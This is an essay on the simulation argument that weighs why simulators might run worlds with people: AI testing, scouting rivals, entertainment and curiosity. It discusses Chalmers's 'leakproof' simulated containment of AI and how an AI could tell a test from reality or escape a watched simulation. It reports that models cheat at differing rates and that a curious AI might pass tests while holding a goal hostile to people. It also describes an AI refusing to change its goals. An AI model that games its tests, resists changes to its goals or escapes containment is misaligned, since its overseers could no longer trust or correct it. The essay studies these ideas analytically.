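Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, estimates a probability of more than 90% that people will run thousands of large social simulations within a century, unless a catastrophe or strict regulation halts technological progress. A large simulation here models at least tens of thousands of minds. He gives only about 60% to simulations with conscious minds becoming feasible in that time and, if they do, about 60% to people deliberately running thousands of them, for a combined probability of about 36%. Even in futures where simulated conscious minds outnumber humans, he expects most large social simulations to contain no conscious minds. These are one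 philosopher's guesses about the next century, not about alien superintelligences. But the reason for expecting simpler simulations to be more common, that they need less computing power, would apply to any agent with other uses for its computers.

### Developing AI inside a simulated world

In a 2009 talk, Chalmers described a "leakproof" singularity, in which people would create superintelligent machines inside a virtual world sealed off from ours. A blog post about the talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), observes that our universe could be such a virtual world.

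In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2013), the philosopher Jesse Prinz used a similar idea to argue against Chalmers, who had claimed that superintelligence will arrive within centuries unless something prevents it. Prinz argued that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, superintelligence would probably exist already. We would then probably be among its simulations, and our creators would be likely to destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them. Prinz didn't accept this conclusion, and thought it showed that something was wrong with Chalmers's argument.

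In *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, Chalmers answers that most simulators probably wouldn't be watching. They might run millions of simulated universes at once, as people leave a program running overnight, and collect the statistics at the end. A dangerous AI is most likely to escape from a simulation that someone is watching, so simulators who weren't watching might have no reason to destroy us. Both philosophers give the simulators motives that fit many different goals, since nearly any agent has reason to avoid a dangerous rival and collect useful statistics.

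It is harder to explain why an AI developer would need a world with people in it. The developer might not know how to design an intelligent machine and so have to evolve one, an option that the roboticist Alan Winfield considers in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence, the singularity*. But as Chalmers notes, artificial evolution could reach intelligence by a very different route from ours. Companies on Earth have built capable AI from human writing with far less computing power than it would take to simulate a civilization. And anyone who can simulate billions of human minds can already make an intelligent machine, so they wouldn't need the simulation for that.

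Testing an AI is a more plausible purpose, because a realistic test might need people. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, discusses whether developers could keep a superintelligence unsure whether it was in the real world. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would notice the difference. If it made a brilliant trade on the real stock market, a billion trades of human intelligence would follow in response over the next day. Developers could easily invent a billion stupid trades, but not a billion that react as people would. If this is right, a convincing test world needs something close to real minds, not a coarse model. It is still unclear why simulators would test their AI among people of the early twenty-first century. They would have a reason if they were going to release it among such people, but civilizations at that stage don't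 have the computers to run the simulation.

### Estimating what rivals want

*Our Reality* describes a use for simulations that does concern creatures like us. It argues that our universe is probably a simulation run by a "paperclip maximizer", meaning a superintelligence that wants as many resources as possible for some goal of its own, almost certainly not paperclips.

The paperclip maximizer expects to meet other superintelligences as it spreads through space. How much of its resources it should put into weapons, and what it could offer in trade, depends on what they want. It can't observe them yet, but it can expect many of them to descend from AIs built by evolved species. The post claims that evolved minds vary much less than superintelligences could, so it makes sense to start with evolved minds. The paperclip maximizer therefore simulates a great many evolved species until they create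 a superintelligence, and works out what kind each would create.

The simulator stops there because a superintelligence running on its computers might be dangerous, and because the real superintelligences might regard being simulated as hostile. An agent with thousands of galaxies would easily have the resources for all this. A reply under the post compares it to the United States sending a long-range bomber to photograph Japan during the Second World War.

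The post lists four premises: humans are likely to create a paperclip maximizer; we are fairly typical of technological species, so others often create one too; such agents will devote significant resources to working out whom they will meet; and we should expect to find ourselves in whichever kind of simulation contains the most observers like us.

A commenter pointed out that the simulator doesn't have to be a paperclip maximizer, since a superintelligence that shared its makers' values would also want to know what was coming. This strengthens the argument because it no longer depends on the simulators' final goals. If nearly every expanding civilization shared this motive, the interest fraction would be high even without human curiosity. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin (2019) likewise expects simulations of how the first human-level AI arises to be among the most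 common kinds, and thinks alien civilizations are more likely than our descendants to be running our simulation.

The argument still works only if the simulator expects to meet other superintelligences. According to the post, though, intelligent life may be so rare, and the universe may be expanding so fast, that a superintelligence would calculate that it will almost certainly never meet another.

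The simulator must also be able to learn something about its rivals' goals from the simulations. The post allows that all superintelligences might be able to predict one another using game theory, in which case there would be no need to simulate anyone. The simulations could also fail if the rivals' goals depend on details they leave out. AI models trained on much the same human writing differ nearly eightyfold in how often they cheat, so someone who had simulated human history in detail, but not how each company trained its models, could have badly misjudged how the models would behave. To get the goals right, the simulator might have to simulate the training too, which comes close to creating the superintelligence it was trying to avoid. One commenter added that a rival would go on changing long after the simulation stopped, though this matters less if Bostrom is right that agents try to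 keep their final goals.

The argument is weakest where it infers that a useful simulation would contain conscious beings. Another commenter observed that people simulate cars and aeroplanes without simulating their molecules. With the computing power needed for one detailed Earth, the simulator could run an enormous number of simplified ones, perhaps with no conscious beings in them. A third commenter replied that the brains must be detailed because the result depends on people's decisions. Even then, a simulator might save computing power by giving detailed minds only to the people whose decisions affect AI. According to the post, many apparent people could be non-conscious.

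A simulator might want to know what share of species build a certain kind of superintelligence. If the true share is about half, 2,500 random histories will typically give an answer within about one percentage point. Getting within a tenth of a point would take 250,000. More runs reduce the error that comes from chance, but not the error from a bad model. A careful simulator might therefore do most of its work with models that need little computing power and run some detailed histories to check them. It wouldn't need to run as many conscious simulations as it could.

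Even if only a tenth of civilizations led to an agent that ran 2,500 detailed histories, simulated histories would outnumber unsimulated ones by 250 to one. But the doubts above apply to all such agents. If simple models are good enough for one superintelligence, they are probably good enough for the others, and then hardly any conscious people are simulated for this purpose anywhere. Suppose three conditions are independent and each has an even chance of being true: that rivals are worth preparing for, that simulating their makers reveals their goals, and that the simulation has to contain conscious people. The probability that all three hold is then one in eight. The even chances are invented, but they show how the conclusion can be improbable even when the motive looks almost universal.

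### Greene's termination risk

An agent with a good reason to run simulations may also have a reason not to. A computer in an unsimulated world ultimately does all the computing in a simulated one. If simulated people build a computer like the one simulating them, and use it to simulate others who do the same, the demand for computing power has no limit. Greene calls this the hanging problem, because the program would never finish. Programmers today usually stop such a program. The simulators could instead change the simulated world so that its inhabitants never built these computers, but then the simulation would no longer show what would really have happened, which was the purpose of running it.

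Greene admits that this extrapolates from how people program now, and that advanced simulators may do things differently. For example, they could slow the simulation down. Its inhabitants wouldn't notice, because they would slow down too, though the computer could still run out of memory.

To show how the risk affects a decision, Greene imagines a computer scientist called Margaret, who is writing a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past life. A simulated Margaret can't tell that she is simulated. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which Margaret decides to run the program. When she has finished writing it, she has to choose, and Greene gives the outcomes these values:

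| | Margaret is unsimulated | Margaret is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | 1 | −1 |
| She doesn't run it | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that Margaret is simulated, running the program has an expected value of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. This is negative when p is more than half. But p depends on what she decides, because every simulated Margaret has the same reasons as the original. If she decides to run the program, the original Margaret probably did too, so she is probably one of the millions of copies. If she decides against it, there are probably no copies.

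In evidential decision theory, the value of an action depends on what we should expect if we learned that we had taken it, and by that standard Margaret should not run the program. In causal decision theory, it depends on what the action would bring about, and the recommended choice changes with her confidence about what she will do. Running the program looks more dangerous as she becomes more certain that she will run it, and safer as she becomes more certain that she won't. Some causal theorists think this leaves her with no stable answer.

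Real stakes would be less evenly balanced. If being shut down is a million times as bad as running the simulations is good, then running them is a mistake even when the chance of shutdown is slightly less than one in a million. Greene compares this with the Large Hadron Collider. He thinks that if physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that its experiments would destroy the world, they would have needed extreme rewards to justify continuing. He concludes that advanced civilizations have a strong reason not to create ancestor-simulations, and that this is also a reason to doubt that we are in one.

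### Harris's argument

Harris builds this into an argument that almost no posthuman civilization will run simulations containing conscious people:

1. A civilization can't be sure that it isn't in a simulation.
2. If it is in one, any simulation it runs will use computing power from the worlds that support it, and that power is finite.
3. As simulated people create further simulations, somebody will eventually create one that the system can't support, and whole simulated worlds may end as a result.
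4. A civilization that wants to survive therefore has a strong reason not to run such simulations.
5. Advanced civilizations are likely to understand the danger and to want to survive, so they will refrain.

A civilization might think it very unlikely that its own simulation would be the fatal one. Harris answers that every civilization could reason like this, and some of them would be wrong. A civilization's simulated people might also destroy it by creating simulations of their own. And if the people running the world it lives in are simulated too, they might not wait for their computers to fail, but protect themselves by shutting down any simulation that begins to create others.

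Humans have been reckless about climate change and nuclear weapons, so critics may doubt that survival is a reliable motive. Harris attributes this recklessness mostly to ignorance and the difficulty of acting together. A country that cuts its emissions or its weapons makes a sacrifice, and may be no safer if others don't do the same. But each civilization has its own reason to avoid simulations, whatever the others do. Harris accepts that simulations might have strategic uses such as gathering intelligence, but thinks ones that use fewer resources, with shorter histories and no conscious beings, would probably serve as well.

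Simulations might also come to need so little computing power that the danger seems to disappear. Harris replies that a civilization could measure only the computing power in its own world. If that world is a simulation, the civilization could infer little about the computer running it, even from an apparently endless supply. No computer can support an infinite number of layers of simulation, however little power each one needs.

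### Agents that would run the risk

Survival is a better basis for this prediction than compassion or boredom, because many goal systems give an agent a reason to survive. But survival can also be a reason to run simulations, since an agent that fears losing a war with an unknown rival may think it more dangerous not to run them. Harris is right that simulations requiring little computation would be safer, but if they were also good enough, an agent worried about a rival would create few conscious people anyway.

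The fear would have to restrain almost every posthuman civilization, because on the figures used earlier for the interest fraction, half of all people would be simulated if only one such civilization in 100,000 ran simulations for one second.

We also can't count on natural selection to remove the exceptions. Harris takes the survival of advanced civilizations as some evidence that they respond to threats to their existence. Greene makes a similar point about individuals who might run simulations on their own. He argues that civilizations that can't stop their members from using dangerous technologies will probably die out before they can simulate anyone. But a civilization in the unsimulated world that is careful with nuclear weapons will survive even if it is careless with simulations, because nobody can shut it down. The choices of unsimulated civilizations also matter most, since there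 are no simulations unless one of them starts running them.

Such a civilization might become confident that nobody is simulating it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would conclude that it was in the real world, partly because reality contains a full explanation of how the AI came to exist and far more computing power than it takes to run one. They allow that it might still worry a little about simulators outside our physics, but say it would have no particular reason to think these simulators would favour an AI that treated humans well. Greene's argument requires simulators to care only about their computers. But simulators might be studying how civilizations come to build simulations, and end the worlds that don't. An agent that thought this about as likely as being shut down for running simulations would have no reason to refrain from running them. Overload seems the more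 natural reason to stop a program only because it is the usual reason people stop one.

The two arguments also interfere with each other. *Our Reality* predicts that our simulation will end or restart once humans lose control to a superintelligence or make sure they never build one, and Turchin expects most simulations to end after modelling the arrival of superintelligence. If they are right, a superintelligence that had been spreading through space for a million years would have good evidence that it was not in a simulation of this kind, so it would have less to fear from running some. A younger one might expect its world to end soon whatever it did, in which case it would gain nothing by refraining.

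Our survival so far is weaker evidence that running simulations is safe. Saad points out that we see no sign of old civilizations running simulations in our universe, so perhaps nobody here has yet been in a position to trigger a shutdown. If our universe were full of such civilizations, we could infer that running simulations doesn't get a universe shut down.

Harris's argument would also be somewhat weaker if everyone accepted it. He notes the irony that civilizations would refrain because they might be in a simulation, while their restraint would be a reason to think they aren't. A civilization certain that all the others had refrained would have nothing to fear, so restraint can last only while some doubt remains. With so much at stake, though, a very small doubt would be enough.

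Other agents, such as one that had nearly achieved its goal, would have little to lose. An agent might also care only about the unsimulated world. If it values real paperclips but not simulated ones, it loses nothing by being shut down in a simulation. In Margaret's place, it would value running the program at 1 if it was unsimulated and at 0 if it was simulated, so it would run the program unless it was certain it was in a simulation.

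## Would future minds seek entertainment?

Hanson expected our descendants to simulate people mostly for fun, whereas a superintelligence preparing to meet its rivals would do it for information. He points out that people love to pretend and to watch others pretend, and that they keep getting better at it, from storytelling and plays to films and virtual reality. Eventually they might be able to walk into an imagined world and talk to simulated people as complex as real ones. Those people wouldn't know they were simulated, and any of us could be one of them.

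Hanson guesses what such simulations would be for by looking at the ones people make now. He expects historians to run some to learn what happened, or what would have happened under other conditions. But he thinks others, "perhaps the vast majority", will be made for their stories and entertainment.

His main example is a customer who wants to spend an evening as a famous film actor at a party at the turn of the millennium. Simulating detail takes a lot of computing power, so the simulation might cover one building for one night. If the customer left to wander the city, the computer might erase the other guests and create people in the streets instead. A simulated guest who knew this and wanted to live would try to keep everyone at the party and make sure they had a good time. She would have less reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation would end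 before she retired and would not include Ethiopia.

Nobody knows that they are at such a party, but Hanson argues that if most of the simulations we might be in would reward the same behaviour, we have some reason to behave that way. He recommends being funny, outrageous, violent, sexy, strange, pathetic or heroic, since these make good stories. He also recommends staying interesting to the famous people around us, in case a simulator is playing one of them.

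### The tastes behind the advice

Most of Hanson's advice starts with an "if" about what our descendants will like. The table shows what each piece requires.

| Advice | What the simulators must be like |
|---|---|
| Be entertaining | They watch for pleasure and enjoy the kinds of stories we do |
| Keep famous people interested | They like playing celebrities and stop when they aren't enjoying themselves |
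| Take part in pivotal events | They care about the turning points of their history |
| Live a praiseworthy life | They like rewarding and punishing people, by moral standards we can guess |
| Live more for today | They end most simulations early |

The advice to live for today depends least on simulators sharing human tastes, because any simulator with limited computing power has a reason to end the simulation early. The advice about pivotal events could also apply to simulators with other tastes, since an agent that simulates us to see what kind of superintelligence we build would care about turning points too. The rest of the advice assumes that simulators enjoy themselves much as we do.

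Hanson recognizes this weakness. He warns that future simulations will differ from today's and expects our distant descendants to find different things entertaining, so he relies on what entertaining stories have in common across times and cultures. This is sensible if the simulators differ only somewhat from us. But all the cultures he can compare are human, so what they share may be specific to our species.

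The analogy with today's entertainment also gives us little reason to expect conscious characters. Film extras only have to look as if they are talking, and Hanson expects very simple programs to play some of the people in a crowd. We still enjoy watching people kill each other, but we now watch actors pretend to do it, whereas a Roman might have predicted that his richest descendants would watch more deaths in bigger arenas. Simulators might likewise prefer characters who only seem to suffer, unless nothing simpler than a conscious mind can hold a convincing conversation.

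Even if most simulations were for entertainment, most simulated people might not be in them. One simulation of all human history would contain about 100 billion people, as many as 500 million simulated parties with 200 conscious guests each. Ten billion future people could hold that many parties in an evening. Entertainment could therefore still account for most simulated people, but we can't infer this from its share of simulations.

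How far anyone should follow the advice depends on how likely they think such a simulation is. If the woman at the party thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Ethiopia doesn't exist, a gift to the poor there keeps nine tenths of its expected value. Mowshowitz, responding to Musk's version of the idea, recommends acting as if we aren't simulated, because most of the value of our decisions is in the worlds where we aren't. This is a good reply for people who care mainly about others, but someone who cares only about staying alive has more reason to try to entertain the simulators.

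### Recreation and direct stimulation

Bostrom suggests that posthumans might see recreation as "merely a very inefficient way of getting pleasure", which they could get with far fewer resources by stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. A civilization that thought this way would not simulate the year 2000 for fun.

This forecast still assumes that posthumans want pleasure and value their hobbies only for the pleasure they bring, although it sounds less anthropomorphic than Hanson's because its posthumans are so unlike us. Many people value their hobbies for other reasons too. If a football supporter's team came last and somebody offered her a drug that would make her feel as though it had won, she might well refuse, because she wants her team to win and not just to feel that it has. A posthuman who wanted to meet her ancestors, rather than just feel the thrill of meeting them, could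 refuse a similar drug for the same reason.

Direct stimulation would keep the interest fraction close to zero only if it also replaced this kind of recreation for almost everybody. Some people today garden even though they have access to drugs that are more intensely pleasant. This is only weak evidence that posthumans would keep their hobbies, because future stimulation might be far safer and more pleasant than any drug.

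A mind that doesn't want pleasure has no reason to make itself want it. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. When told that it could redesign itself to pursue happiness, the AI judges the change by its existing goal, as Häggström's paperclip maker does. It declines because being happy would use resources that could have gone into cubes. Most of us would likewise refuse a pill that made us obsessed with titanium cubes, even though we would be glad afterwards that we had taken it.

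Yudkowsky and Soares add that wanting happiness doesn't seem to be a common feature of possible minds. Whether it is common depends on how we weight the possible minds, but the titanium example shows at least that a mind could fully understand pleasure without seeking it.

### Looking for information

A security guard may watch a dozen screens all night without enjoying any of it. An agent could watch a simulated world in the same way, because it might see something useful. We can work out how much this watching is worth to an agent even if it feels no curiosity.

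Suppose the agent has ten rounds and can use either of two machines in each. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives either 1 every time or nothing every time, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. If it uses only the first machine, it gets a total of 5. If it tries the second machine first and gets 1, it stays there and ends with 10. If it gets nothing, it switches to the first machine and ends with 4.5 from the remaining nine rounds. Trying the second machine first therefore gives an average total of 7.25.

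| Rounds left | Safe machine only | Trying the unknown machine first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.25 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 50 | 74.75 | 24.75 |

With one round left, the agent gains nothing from exploring, because it can't use what it learns. With more rounds left, it has a reason to explore, but only once. After that, it knows which machine is better and uses that one until the end.

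A person who enjoys variety may behave differently. Suppose the second machine turns out to pay 1, and she values each change of machine at 0.3. Staying with the better machine gives her 1 per round, while alternating gives her an average of 0.75 in payments plus 0.3 in enjoyment, or 1.05. So she keeps switching until the game ends, even though she has nothing left to learn. Novelty is a final goal for her, whereas the other agent sought it only as a means.

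The value of information is seldom this easy to calculate. Someone who notices an odd patch of earth can't work out the chance that treasure is buried there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a mind without curiosity might dig, because it could notice that looking into oddities has often been useful and adopt a policy of doing so whenever it takes little effort. Such a mind might even do better than we do, because human curiosity evolved long before science. Students who enjoy stories about Thor's lightning bolts are often bored by the physics of lightning, which is far more useful.

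They also imagine a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up one galaxy over a million years trying every plausible recipe. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that forever. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care. An agent that simulated people as a means to something else might treat us like the recipes, running many different simulations at first and then stopping once it had learned what it needed.

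### Other kinds of boredom

In his 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities most important for the future to keep. That is why he doesn't want people to assume that every intelligent mind will feel boredom.

Humans get bored with only some kinds of repetition. We don't get bored with breathing, or with thinking, though all our thoughts may come from the same few mental processes. But we do get bored with replaying the same level of a video game, even if the colours change slightly. Yudkowsky suggests that we want novelty at a middle level, between the basic processes that keep us going and the general abilities and values that make us who we are. This taste may have evolved because it led us to explore, but we now value variety for its own sake.

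Aliens could differ from us in how much novelty they want and in what they count as new. If they had no taste for novelty, their whole civilization might play the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever made, over and over. If a slightly different shade of colour was enough to make something new to them, most of what they did would look repetitive to us. And if they got bored more easily than we do, they might look at one day in one human's life and ignore the rest of us.

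These possibilities make it hard to predict what simulators who want entertainment would run. An audience with no sense of repetition might run one perfect evening a trillion times, creating a huge number of simulated people but only one short piece of history. An easily bored audience might create a trillion different worlds, at most one of them human. Hanson's forecast of many varied scenes from the human past depends on simulators getting bored much as we do.

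Even people differ in what bores them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, probably Robin Hanson (others call him Robin), asked whether it described human boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He said that plenty of people are happy to succeed in the same way year after year, and thought that when they do want something new, such as a new car, it is often for the status. Another commenter replied that these people's lives still change a good deal from year to year, and that they couldn't bear anything as repetitive as a single game level. Both may be right. But if people disagree this much about what is dull, we can't be confident that a simulator would switch off the same worlds as Musk would.

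### The case for built-in curiosity

Some people think curiosity is more than a human taste, because a machine may need it to learn. Suppose engineers reward a robot only when it brings them coffee. A robot that starts by moving at random may never bring any, so it would have no reward to learn from. If they also reward it for discovering how things work, it can learn about doors, then cups, then the coffee machine. Knowledge is useful for almost any goal, so engineers could give the same kind of curiosity to robots with very different jobs.

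Something similar may have happened to animals. The psychology paper *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that looking for information is so important to learning that animals may have come to value it for its own sake, through evolution or during development. It proposes that boredom is a signal that helps an animal choose between exploiting what it knows and exploring something new.

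The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has given a formal account of how to build such curiosity into a machine. His idea is to reward the machine for finding ways to compress its experience, meaning to store the same observations in fewer bits:

curiosity reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Suppose a machine sees a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1. At first it stores each digit separately, which takes 1,000 bits. Then it finds the pattern and replaces the digits with a rule that takes, say, 20 bits. Its reward is the 980 bits it saved. If it sees the same digits again, it gets no reward because it has nothing left to compress. It also gets no reward for a thousand random digits, because they still take about 1,000 bits however long it studies them. So, like a bored person, the machine has a reason to move on from both patterns it has already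 learned and data with no pattern to learn.

Engineers can reward a machine for something like our taste for novelty, but that doesn't mean the machine will be interested in people. It could study pebbles, or a simple program that produces endlessly complicated patterns. People seem to be born with a tendency to notice faces and voices, which directs a child's curiosity towards other people. A machine would need something else to direct its curiosity towards people, such as training on human writing.

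Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI that started out curious might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation of what was worth knowing. It would have reason to do so if it valued discovery only as a means to other goals. But if it valued discovery for its own sake, it would refuse the change for the same reason that the titanium-cube AI refused happiness.

They accept that this could happen, since training might turn an AI's useful habits into final goals, as evolution did with ours, and an AI rewarded early for exploring might develop instincts of its own. So both sides expect capable AIs to look for information, but they disagree about whether AIs will also come to want it for its own sake and how much that desire would resemble ours. The case for built-in curiosity is strongest for a system that is still learning and rarely gets any other reward, and weaker for a superintelligence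 that can work out what it needs to know.

### Whether a curious AI would keep us

Musk is relying on an AI to have this taste and on people to satisfy it. He made the case again in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October 2026. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a condensed Chinese translation, he said that developers should build curiosity about everything in the universe deep into an AI. Such an AI, he said, would value human civilization as a sample of what evolution can produce, and would observe us from a distance without trying to rule us, like chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

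In February, Patel had objected that humans want to understand the universe but aren't trying to spread chimpanzees through it. Musk answered that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to protect some of their habitat. But people protect chimpanzees partly because they care about them, whereas people put a chimpanzee named Ham in a capsule because they wanted to learn about spaceflight.

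The blogger Scott Alexander made this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), soon after Musk founded xAI. He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity is usually bad for the flies. A curious AI might want to see people suffer as well as flourish, perhaps using one half of humanity as a control group for the other. It might also lose interest. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to less pleasant experiments once they found out. Musk could reply that people, unlike rats, keep doing new things, but Alexander thinks that after studying us for a thousand years, the AI might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

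Musk's best argument is that killing humanity would destroy irreplaceable information. This doesn't depend on the AI sharing our tastes, because any agent that might need the information later has a reason to keep it. But an AI could keep the information without keeping us alive. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that cared about its history might preserve our brains, or a digital record of how our atoms were arranged. Such a record wouldn't show what we would have done next, but a simulation might. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, get rid of the originals, and run many crude simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones. If he is right, curiosity is a better reason to expect simulated people than to expect living ones to survive.

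Mowshowitz adds that wanting to understand the universe isn't the same as wanting to observe interesting things. An AI that wants to know where humanity will go could be surest of the answer if humanity went nowhere. Alexander imagines a similar case, in which developers reward an AI whenever it seems curious. It explores jungles and distant moons, and passes every test. But it has learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it would know best if the solar system were empty.

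Alexander also worries that an AI curious about complexity might prefer random noise to people, since noise is more complex by some formal measures. Schmidhuber's reward avoids this problem because the machine can't learn to compress noise. But an AI with that reward could still do without us by setting itself endless artificial puzzles, each with a hidden pattern slightly harder to find than the last, and solving them for a steady reward. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity could be satisfied by some such substitute for people, which we would find very boring.

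People might fare no better under an AI that wanted truth above all else. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. Laboratories and computers would produce more from the same resources. The AI might still keep some people if doing so took almost no resources, but it would have no reason to care whether they were happy or free.

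In his most recent interview, which the magazine Tablet released on 1 December 2026, Musk was asked why we have seen no aliens. One possible explanation he gave, Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026) reports, is that people may be too primitive to interest more advanced forms of life. But a superintelligence would also be far more advanced than we are, so he needs a reason to think that it would find us more interesting than the aliens do. He could say that its developers will have trained it to, but then our safety would depend on the training and not on how interesting we are.

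In the same interview, he suggested that the simulators' own world may be much duller than ours. We would expect this if they make worlds for the reasons we make films, since films are usually livelier than their viewers' lives. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a condensed Chinese translation of this December interview, also includes his recollection that he read from morning to night as a child because he couldn't stand being bored. He is predicting that simulators share his own dislike of boredom, though that doesn't make him wrong about them.

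He also proposed that AI should maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. This goal would be a better basis for our survival than curiosity, because it explicitly includes people, who wouldn't have to compete with robots or lizards for the AI's attention. Developers would still have to define freedom of action and get the AI to pursue it.

### AI agents with nothing to do

Researchers can at least observe what current AI systems do when nobody gives them a task. In 2025 the computer scientist Stefan Szeider ran 18 trials of agents with no assigned task, using six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agents could keep notes and continue from one cycle to the next. Some took on long projects, while others investigated how their own thinking worked or developed theories about what they were. What they did depended heavily on the model, and some models did the same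 kind of thing in every run.

That year, Anthropic similarly let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other about anything. In at least nine out of ten conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. Where people would probably have changed the subject, many of the conversations drifted into expressions of gratitude and spiritual unity, and some ended in emoji or near silence.

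Yudkowsky and Soares mention a less formal case, an AI called Truth Terminal, whose operators ran it in a loop and let it post freely on Twitter. This is an anecdote about one system, and repeatedly feeding a model its own output can turn a slight tendency into a dominant one.

These cases show that some models keep acting when they have no task, and that different models do different things, but not that any of them was entertaining itself. Human writing includes many stories about machines that wonder whether they are conscious, so the models may have been continuing a familiar story, as Claude Opus 4 probably was when it wrote about making paperclips. "Do whatever you like" is also an instruction, and a model trained to be helpful may respond with something likely to interest the reader.

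A better test with the two machines would be to let an agent learn how much reward each one gives, then see whether it keeps switching even though it gets less reward each time it switches to the worse machine. If it did, and it wasn't making a mistake or checking whether the rewards had changed, that would be some evidence that it valued variety for its own sake. A model trained on human text might still switch because people do, so researchers would also need to test agents that had never learned from such text.

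## Inferring the simulators' motives from the world we see

Researchers can test whether an AI agent prefers variety, but nobody can run such a test on a simulator. If we are simulated, our only evidence about the simulators is the world around us, including the fact that it contains people.

Simulators could be unlike people and still simulate human beings, just as people breed laboratory mice in huge numbers for purposes no mouse would think of. So even if nobody is as interested in human beings as human beings are, we can't infer that the simulators must be like people too. To work out what kind of simulator might have made us, we need to know how many simulated people each kind produces, just as we need to know how many mice each kind of breeder produces to work out who bred a particular mouse.

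### How many simulations each kind runs

The same is true of simulators. The probability that ours is of a given kind is proportional to how common that kind is, multiplied by how many simulations of people like us each one runs:

P(kind k, if we are simulated) = (s_k × n_k) / (the sum of s × n over all kinds)

Here s_k is the share of advanced civilizations of kind k, and n_k is the average number of simulations of people like us that each of them runs.

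Suppose that one civilization in 1,000 has human-like interests and runs a million such simulations, while the other 999 run an average of 100 each. The others then run 99,900 in total, so about 91% of the simulations have human-like makers. If the others instead average 100,000 each, they run 99.9 million in total, and only about 1% of the simulations do.

| Average number run by each of the other 999 | Their total | Share of simulations with human-like makers |
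|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99,900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 99,900,000 | 1% |

Most alien minds may have no use for simulated people, so the wide range of possible minds doesn't by itself show that our simulators are alien. We also can't conclude that they are human-like just because we are human. If aliens are common enough, they could account for nearly all simulated people, even if each alien civilization simulated us much less often than a human-like one would.

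We also can't infer much about a typical alien civilization from an average of 100 simulations of people per civilization. One civilization in 10,000 might run a million while the rest run none. Our simulators could then be a rare kind of alien with an unusual interest in us, and we could learn almost nothing about them from what most aliens want.

These figures are based on the assumption that all simulations have the same number of people. If some have many more than others, we have to count people instead of simulations. Bostrom considers simulations of a single person's life, in which everybody else is a "shadow-person", simulated just well enough to keep the one complete mind from noticing anything wrong. There would have to be about 100 billion of these single-person simulations for every ancestor-simulation before most simulated people were in them.

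### Reading motives from the details

We might hope to learn more from what our world is like. Suppose that researchers and entertainers simulate equal numbers of people, and that 90% of the researchers' people lead uneventful lives, compared with 10% of the entertainers'. A simulated person with an uneventful life should then be 90% confident that their simulator is a researcher.

The calculation is correct, but we would probably choose the percentages by imagining what an audience would find dull. An audience that enjoyed watching people wait for buses would reverse them. The percentages could reflect our own tastes, as believers' guesses about God's opinions can, and the result would still look like an inference from evidence.

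The suffering in our world is better evidence, since it counts against the simulators having the compassion that Pearce expects of posthumans. Bostrom mentions a far-fetched exception, in which the simulators skip the painful parts of our lives and give us false memories of them. He points out, though, that nobody can seriously believe this while in pain.

### Simulated people who are not like their makers

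Joe Carlsmith has examined why the existence of many simulated people should make us think that we are among them. He imagines waking up in a white room with a number on your hand. A sign says that ten people are in identical rooms, that nine of them are simulated, and that somebody drew the numbers from a hat. If you believe the sign, you should be about 90% confident that you are simulated. But if the sign also says that the nine simulated people are squid-people with tentacles, you can see that you have arms and conclude that you are not simulated.

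Our position is more like the squid case than it seems. If our descendants simulate the twenty-first century, they will get many details wrong, and probably none of their simulations will include the exact books on Carlsmith's shelves. So if he accepts this story about the future, he can look at his books and conclude that he isn't in any of those simulations.

Carlsmith thinks this is a bad way to escape the argument, and he offers a better version of the argument that starts before anyone has observed anything. In his example, a world has one unsimulated twenty-first century and nine simulated ones, and a particular bookshelf will turn up in one of them. Nothing about the books favours one century over another, so each should get a probability of 10%. Finding out that the bookshelf is yours doesn't change this, so you should be 90% confident that you are simulated.

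The same reasoning applies to the squid. Suppose humans plan to simulate only squid-people, who will wrongly believe they are going to simulate some other animal. Then we should also consider a world in which some other animal simulates humans, who wrongly believe they are going to simulate squid. Even if every civilization simulated only creatures unlike itself, we could still be simulated, and our simulators would be unlike us.

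Carlsmith has doubts about this version too. It requires us to decide which possible worlds are similar enough to deserve similar probabilities, and the answer can depend on how we describe them, as it did with the random chords. The number of possible arrangements can also outweigh how likely we think each one is. Suppose we think humans simulating squid is ten times as likely as any particular arrangement in which we are simulated, but there are 1,000 such arrangements, one for each simulated planet we might be on. We should then think we are 100 times as likely to be simulated as not.

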